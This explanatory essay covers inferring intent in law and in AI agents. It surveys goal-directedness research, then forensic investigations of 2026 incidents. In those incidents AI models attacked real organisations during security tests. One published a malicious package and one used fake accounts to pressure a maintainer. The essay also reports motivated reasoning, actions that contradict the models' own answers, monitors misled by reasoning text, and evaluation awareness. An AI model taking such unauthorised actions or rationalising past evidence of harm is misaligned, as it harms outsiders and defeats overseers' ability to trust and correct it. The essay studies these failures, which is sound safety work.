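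| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed | Never considers what the step is for |

Anscombe's man who pumps poisoned water knows that he is poisoning people, but that is not his purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether he intends the deaths, but a court applying the Code can convict him of murder either way, since purpose or knowledge is enough. English law keeps the word "intention" but allows a similar result. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew it was virtually certain to result from their actions. Motive usually affects the sentence more than the verdict, as it did for the mother who killed her son out of compassion.

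Jurors have to infer these states of mind from conduct and circumstances, such as preparation, choice of weapon, earlier threats and attempts to hide the evidence. They may reason that people usually intend the natural results of their actions, but they cannot treat this as a fixed rule. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that "the law presumes" people intend such results. The jurors might have taken this to mean that they had to find intent unless the defendant disproved it.

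American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour, as Bond and DePaulo note, even though demeanour is weak evidence of lying. People are better at grading states of mind when the facts are clear. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), by Shen and colleagues, found that volunteers who read short scenarios could reliably recognise purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but had trouble distinguishing knowledge from recklessness. The study doesn't show how often juries are right in real trials, where the facts are in dispute and nobody has an independent record of what the defendant was thinking.

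### What a company knows and intends

To convict a company of a crime that requires intent, a court must decide whose state of mind counts. English courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who represents the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but one store had only full-price packets on the shelf because its manager had failed to check. The House of Lords decided that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own, so Tesco was not guilty.

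This approach makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their senior staff are further from the work. A 2023 UK law made it easier to hold companies responsible for economic crimes by their senior managers. US federal courts go further and can hold a company responsible for a crime by any employee who was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit.

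Neither approach works well if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by giving a teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but didn't. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape responsibility by doing so.

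The objection is that no one person may have had all the combined knowledge. Suppose one employee of a software company knows that a verification step is the only safeguard against false updates, and another knows that a colleague has deleted it. Together they have enough information to tell that users are in danger, but neither realizes it. Anyone who pooled what they know would conclude that the company knowingly exposed its users, when its real failure may have been that the two never spoke. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case, another federal appeals court refused to let the US government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims by combining pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own.

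Pooling different people's intentions works even less well than pooling their knowledge, because innocent aims don't add up to a guilty one in the way that separate facts can add up to a new fact. The Bank of New England jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, and the judge allowed it to infer this from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules across the organisation. That inference is about how the bank was run and doesn't require a hidden plan. Whether a group can have intentions of its own is a separate philosophical question.

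### What these judgements take for granted

Jurors can infer that someone who held a pillow over a sleeping person's face knew it might kill them, because nearly every adult knows this. They are relying on psychology they share with the defendant. An AI system may know far more than a juror about rare poisons and still overlook something obvious to any adult. "It must have known" and "nobody would do that by accident" are therefore weaker arguments when made about an AI system.

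Investigators also look at a person's history for debts, grudges and earlier offences, and assume that the person who made a threat in March is the one who carried it out in June. But an AI agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Its operator may also run hundreds of copies at once, so the copy that did the damage may never have seen the message that seems to explain it.

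Many of these methods work because people have something to lose. Fear of the consequences affects polygraph results, the threat of prison discourages witnesses from lying, and costly signals are informative because the sender gives something up to send them. An AI agent may have no money, freedom or reputation of its own. If it pays a deposit with its operator's money, the deposit may show how much the operator trusts the agent, but little about what the agent is trying to do.

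## Do AI systems have goals that can be measured?

Asking what an AI agent was trying to do assumes that it had a goal. Most AI agents run on language models, and researchers disagree about whether these models have goals. Some think they do, some think the models only play characters that have goals, and others think there isn't yet good evidence either way.

### Beliefs, characters or too little evidence

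A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word of a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that forming a picture of the world can be a good way to do this, in reply to the doubt that such training could produce beliefs or goals. Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A second program could work out from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited that activity to change the contents of a square, the model's choice of moves changed too. The model also did equally well after openings left out of its training, so it wasn't just repeating memorized games.

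Knowing what is on a board is more like having a belief than a goal. For evidence of goals, Goldstein and Levinstein look at coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. An observer can predict much of this by assuming that the agent wants to meet the user's specification, which on Dennett's view counts in favour of its having goals. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) draws on language instead. A library only passes on what its authors meant, but a language model can make up a name for something new, which is easier to explain if the model intends to refer to that thing.

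Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection to the claim that language models have goals is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another has no interest in it. In that case, what an investigator learns about one conversation may not apply to the next. The other is that the model may always have the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. This is hard to test, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Overall, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world but inconclusive evidence that the models have goals.

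Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that the goals a model appears to have belong to the characters it plays. The same model can play a patient tutor or, if a user coaxes it, someone who makes threats. On this account, the threatening character appears to want to cause harm, but the model itself doesn't want anything. This explains well why a model's apparent goals are unstable, since a change in the prompt's wording can bring out a different character.

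The best reply is that a model's role-play can have real consequences. Unlike an actor playing a thief, who doesn't really steal anything, a model that plays an attacker and has a working email account sends real emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that in such cases the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. It recommends thinking about this character's psychology in human terms. If this is right, an observer can still use goals to predict what the model will do, even if those goals belong to the Assistant rather than to the model itself.

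Others think that claims about AI goals go beyond the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to the animals and lacked a strong theory. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a single striking transcript. But the objection is to poor evidence, so well-controlled experiments could answer it.

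### Where a goal can come from

Suppose an AI agent deleted the step that verifies updates. Its goal might have come from the prompt, if its operator asked for a faster program. It might have belonged to a character, if earlier messages led the model to play a hacker. Or it might have come from training, if developers rewarded the model for making programs faster without penalising it for removing safeguards.

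These explanations lead to different predictions. A goal from the prompt should disappear when the operator changes the instructions, and a character's goal should disappear when the model stops playing that character. A goal from training could survive both changes and show up in other tasks.

Goals from different sources can also conflict. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly. An operator who asks that model for slow, careful work may get something in between.

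### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The observer uses the noisy-choice model and sets β, the degree of rationality, to whatever value gives the best predictions. For a single decision with n options, the measure is the average of

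ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)

where P(choice) is the probability that the model gave to the option the agent chose.

Suppose there are two options, and the agent picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The best value of β makes the model predict exactly that. Its average score is then

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

Random choice gives each option a probability of one half, for a score of ln 0.5, or −0.693. This is about 0.37 nats below the goal-based model's score. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as a bit is for logarithms to base 2. A gain of one nat means that the model typically gave the agent's choice about 2.7 times as much probability as random choice did, and a gain of 0.37 nats means about 1.4 times as much. These ratios multiply across choices, so if the agent serves the goal in nine choices out of ten, the ten choices together are about 40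 times as likely under the goal-based model as under random choice.

| How often the agent picks the option that serves the goal | Gain over random choice, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The last row has the same score as the 90% row because β can be negative. An agent that nearly always avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that nearly always seeks it, and neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer could give avoidance a negative score to tell the two apart.

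The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, agents took the best path to a target area on a grid, and their scores for reaching it fell as the researchers made the area larger. More routes lead to a larger area, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

The most important result for inferring motives is MacDermott and colleagues' proof that an agent that can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step will seem at least as strongly directed at that step as at the outcome. For example, an attacker who can steal users' savings only by getting into their machines will seem at least as determined to get into the machines as to steal the money, even if the attacker has no other use for access. A high score for access therefore doesn't show whether the attacker wants it for its own sake.

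The observer also has to choose which outcomes to measure. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text would reveal little, since any consistent behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving that way. A strongly goal-directed agent can also get a low score if the observer doesn't think to measure the outcome it is pursuing.

### A goal or a set of reactions?

A system can do better than chance without having a plan. A robot that turns right at every wall might always get out of a particular maze, and it would then score highly for the goal of leaving.

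In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg instead compared two explanations of a moving triangle. In the "agent" explanation, the triangle usually takes one of the best steps towards one of four balloons. In the "device" explanation, it reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The researchers started with equal probabilities for the two explanations and updated those probabilities using Bayes' rule.

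When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation made its path more than 100 million times as likely as the agent explanation did. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 900 times as likely as the device explanation did. The agent explanation also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, since simple reactions would seldom have led it there. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent explanation fit better only if it allowed for a change of goal. An observer who assumes that goals never change could therefore mistake an agent for a device.

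The method gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving along a random path was a device, although the triangle was not reacting to anything. The method has only two explanations to choose from, so it selects the better-fitting one even when both fit poorly.

Orseau and colleagues stress that the answer depends on what the observer knows and how easily they can use each explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near this temperature" is about as simple as "turn on the heating when it gets cold". For a neural network that plays Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A large language model has an even longer mechanical description, so a goal will nearly always look like the simpler explanation. A tougher test would compare the goal with another short explanation, such as "the model is imitating what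 people usually write in that situation".

### When inability looks like indifference

An agent that fails at a task may not have been trying, or it may not have been able to do it. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with the best that its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

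In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. Each model is scored on how fully it uses its abilities. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres. A model skilled enough to average 17 centimetres that only manages 16.5 scores 0.75. A less skilled model that can average 16 centimetres, and does, scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

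To estimate those abilities, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

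The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method also assumes that models try harder on the separate parts than on the whole task. If a model deliberately did badly on the parts too, the researchers would underestimate its ability and might wrongly conclude that it was doing its best on the whole task.

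### What one agent knew about its maze

Researchers can also look inside the model to check whether an agent that failed had misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floor to dense mazes.

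All of the agent's moves were optimal on open grids, but only 67% were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. These results suggest that the agent was responding to the structure of the task rather than to one familiar layout.

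But the agent was distracted by keys it didn't need. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting, which would mean that its training interfered with the goal in the prompt.

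The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but were less accurate about walls. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with a faulty map.

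That figure probably overstates how many mistakes a faulty map caused. The agent had only four possible moves, so a wrong move would sometimes fit a faulty map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

Evidence that the agent used this map is weaker than in the Othello experiment. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the agent's moves changed only if they did this in every layer at once. Being able to read information from one place in a network does not prove that the model uses it there. The probes also tested for the model's beliefs about the grid, including where the goal was, so the evidence that the agent was trying to reach it still came from its moves.

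### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its premise is that any measure based on behaviour depends on how the observer describes the situation. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, searching is no better than wandering as a way to get cheese. This example is not a serious problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives every path a score of zero. That score means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese, and the observer would have to add cheese to the maze to find out.

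Another premise is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. A single run can't show which, but replacing the cheese with bread would help show whether the mouse wants cheese or any food. Some finer distinction will always remain, though it may not affect what the observer needs to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard's next premise is that the measures break down when agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the first has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The second may be reasoning about the first in the same way, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for anyone investigating many AI agents at once. But a goal that is too hard to calculate may still exist, and Rajcic and Søgaard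 themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

They also argue that looking inside a system doesn't avoid these problems. Their first reason is that different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. Their second reason is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

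This experiment is weak evidence about AI agents. The networks only sorted points into groups, and did not have to plan or act. The program analyzed their fixed weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues' probes used the activity of a running model and recovered useful information about its goal's location. Rajcic and Søgaard's program could not find the difference, but a better one might have.

They conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system alone. The scores described here do all depend on the observer's choice of goals, outcomes and rival explanations, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on what the observer measures it against, yet two people who measure it against the road should get the same answer. Similarly, two observers who agree on the possible goals and on what to measure can check each other's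 predictions, and either observer could turn out to be wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to place AI systems in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what the systems want. This would produce useful evidence, but an observer would still have to decide what counts as persisting. An agent that tries a second way into a server after the first fails is persisting if its goal was to get in, but has started a new task if its goal was to test the first entrance.

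## How do investigators find out why an AI system did something?

Measures of goal-directedness describe how an agent behaves across many choices, but after an incident investigators usually want to explain a single episode. With an AI system, they often have a complete record of it. The researchers Aditya and Gerson, who call this work model forensics, imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug in the program that monitors the agent. The agent may be trying to escape supervision, or it may have made a mistake. The company has to respond either way, but the two problems need very different fixes.

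Developers faced questions like this about several real attacks in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

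Anthropic studied three of the cases closely. In the first, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In the second, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations after its assigned target shut down. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's.

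### Reading the chain of thought

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts or answers. This text shows how the model interpreted its situation and gives investigators explanations to test. For example, Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, so a belief that the site was fake probably does not explain why it attacked the site.

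A model doesn't write down everything that influences it, and it may write a justification for something it would have done anyway. On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

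One reason for the change was an experiment with fresh copies of the model, which had not taken part in the attack. Anthropic showed them the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. They judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the result as real after only 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation after 72%, and did not address the question after the other 27%.

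This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. It is weaker evidence of bias, because Mythos 5 had good reason at first to expect a simulation and the fresh instances did not. Suppose a model thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is real, then sees a result four times as likely from a real system as from a simulated one. It should raise its estimate only to 17%. But three independent results like this should raise it to 77%, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Its results were not fully independent, since a good enough replica of the internet would have produced all of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

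The research model ran tests but wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a fresh instance interpreted 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

A model's justifications can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, but about half of them when given only the actions and their results.

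### Asking the model

Investigators can also interrupt a recorded episode with a question. They cut the transcript at a chosen moment, add a message from a human and have the model generate a reply. Unlike a police interviewer, they can repeat this hundreds of times from the same moment, and the model has no memory of the earlier interviews.

Anthropic used this method to see how Mythos 5's answers changed during the incident. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. The share had dropped to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package. By then, the model had seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

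The wording of a question can change the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less without having received any new evidence.

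Opus 4.7 also contradicted itself. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission. This doesn't prove that it knew this during the attack. The second question raised a point that had almost never appeared in its reasoning, and may have hinted at the expected answer.

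An AI system's answers about why it did something are most useful when investigators compare what it says when asked in different words and at different times. A confession that appears only after a leading question is weak evidence of motive, as it would be from a person.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, investigators change one feature of a situation to see whether the behaviour changes. In a 2026 case study, Aditya and Gerson used such tests to find out why Kimi K2.5, a language model, sometimes blew the whistle on a company. They asked the model to improve an email seeking investment for a business in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client was using the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email.

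The researchers first replaced the surveillance with ordinary content. The warnings stopped completely, which confirmed that the model was reacting to the surveillance. They then read its reasoning and listed possible motives, including ethical concern, fear of breaking the law, and a wish to protect the investors or the company. They also considered conditions that might make the model more willing to act on a motive, such as believing that no human would catch the problem.

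| Change to the situation | Runs in which the model gave a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several factors removed together | About 3% |
| All surveillance content replaced | 0% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times as large an effect as removing any other single factor. But the model's explanations for its edits included many motives at once, and ethics was not the most common. An investigator who ranked the motives by how often they appeared in those explanations would have put the wrong one first.

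Ethics was not the whole explanation either, since Aditya and Gerson found that the rate of warnings followed how much money the recipient had at stake. When they kept the content the same but changed the recipient, Kimi K2.5 gave a warning in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If the model's only motive had been to expose wrongdoing, it should have warned the reporter and the regulator more often, since they were well placed to act.

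Testing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model gives a warning whenever it sees either an ethical problem or a legal one. If both are present, removing only one doesn't stop the warning, so testing each separately would suggest that neither matters. Aditya and Gerson found something similar. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it noticeably reduced the warnings once they had removed several other motives.

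It can also be hard to tell what an edit has changed. Removing the ethical content may make the company seem less of a legal or financial risk as well, so ethical concern may not account for the whole drop from 65% to 35%. The evidence that this content mattered most is stronger than the evidence for any particular motive.

### Running the episode again

Resampling applies the same idea to a recorded episode. Investigators run the model again from a chosen point, often after editing the record, and count how often it repeats the behaviour. Anthropic did this for each of its three main cases.

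| Model | What it wrote about its target | With evidence that the target was real | With an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Went ahead about 45% of the time, as it did without the evidence | Never uploaded the package by its original route after a message that it had reached the public internet |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns, compared with 0% when the company's name was fictitious | Always stopped after researchers added a sentence to its reasoning saying the target was real |
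| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% without the evidence | Never acted against it after a note prohibiting access |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. A domain registration record showing that the website belonged to a business several years old made no difference, because the model already knew that the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate of the behaviour from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. Opus 4.7 was like a locksmith who opens the wrong house because its address is nearly the same as the client's. It was still careless, since it hardly ever asked whether it had permission.

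The research model responded only weakly to signs that its target was real. In the original episode, it stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue despite the warning signs, it might never have stopped.

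In another test, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time its assigned target shut down. This suggests that it had attacked other systems because it thought it had to keep working on the task, and is hard to reconcile with any interest in the break-ins themselves.

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. When investigators gave it evidence that the internet was real, just as it was about to commit to the upload, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about as often as before. If it had attacked mainly because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Telling it unambiguously that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading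 the package as planned, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Aditya and Gerson found something similar in DeepSeek R1, another language model, which deceived people in one test to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it.

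Resampling doesn't depend on the model explaining itself, but it has limits. The edited record still contains the harmful steps the model took before the restart, so a rerun can't show how the model would have behaved from the beginning. A sentence added to the model's reasoning may also work as an instruction rather than a belief. Another language model judges most of the results, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

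### Looking at internal activity

Investigators with access to the model itself can compare what it writes with its internal activity. Anthropic used two tools for this. One, a natural language autoencoder, translates a pattern of activity into a paragraph of English. The other measures how closely a pattern resembles the activity that normally comes before a particular word.

At 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, but at 44 of them the first tool's descriptions indicated that it was real. The second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" in 11.6% of the text where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% of the text in similar passages, although the model had not written anything tentative. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not express.

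The first tool's descriptions can also include made-up details. Some mentioned "building a justification for continuing", which could mean that the model was rationalising or only that its answer gave reasons to continue. Anthropic therefore treats these results as weak evidence. It still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though its July mistake came from taking the chain of thought at face value.

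Some researchers want to build a deception detector, a program that learns to recognise lying from a model's internal activity. They need examples of statements the model made while believing the opposite, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that it is often unclear what a model believes. Even a perfect detector might find nothing in a case like Mythos 5's, because the model would have been mistaken rather than lying if its wish to finish the task had distorted its reasoning until it believed its own justifications.

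### Acting against its own answers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026 during a security challenge in which it had deliberately given models internet access. In 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

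In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute said in August that it did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In October, it published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The model had used a summary of its progress to continue a long task. The investigators rewrote this summary in neutral language because the original called real people "personas". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from each version in a simulation,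 and separately asked it what would happen if it attacked.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still carried on with the attack in 3 of 25 runs. These figures include runs in which it only prepared an attack.

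Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three of the models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A model can answer a direct question correctly without considering that answer while it works on a task. Models mentioned real harm in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to predict whether the model will take it.

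They also looked at how each model answered when asked whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not real, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, which assumed that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated a date in 2026 as suspicious, although that was the correct year.

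All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They compiled the list of invalid arguments after reading the models' answers, so it may not capture every kind of mistake equally well. But they used the same list for every model, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

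This case is difficult for goal inference because the method usually treats an agent's beliefs and goals as separate, and here the goal seems to have influenced what the model said it believed. It is also a case of contradictory belief, and on Dennett's view there may be no fact about exactly what the agent believes in such cases. The experiments still support a useful prediction, which is that evidence that someone will get hurt is not enough to make Mythos 5 stop.

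### Better training or better guessing?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Later Anthropic models did so less often than earlier ones.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
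| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

AI systems with similar rates can have different motives. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but when Opus 5.5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if those obstacles disappeared.

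XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. Anthropic suspects that training caused the improvement. It designed a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. It gave the test to models at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in the training to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it could not have trained the model to do well on this test. Anthropic also found that adding more training in good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

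The other possible explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. UK AISI considers it a key problem for tests of this kind, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, wrote this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that evaluation awareness caused the improvement, but they don't conclude that it did.

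The more often a model suspects a test, the more of a drop in attacks that suspicion could explain. Suppose a newer model attacks in 1 of 100 runs and suspects a test in 30 of the others. Even if it would otherwise have attacked in all 30, its rate would be 31%, about half of Mythos 5's. If it suspected a test in 70 runs, its true rate might be as high as 71%, and investigators couldn't tell whether it had improved on Mythos 5. This calculation works only if the model writes down its suspicions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, according to Anthropic, an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from one set of evaluations.

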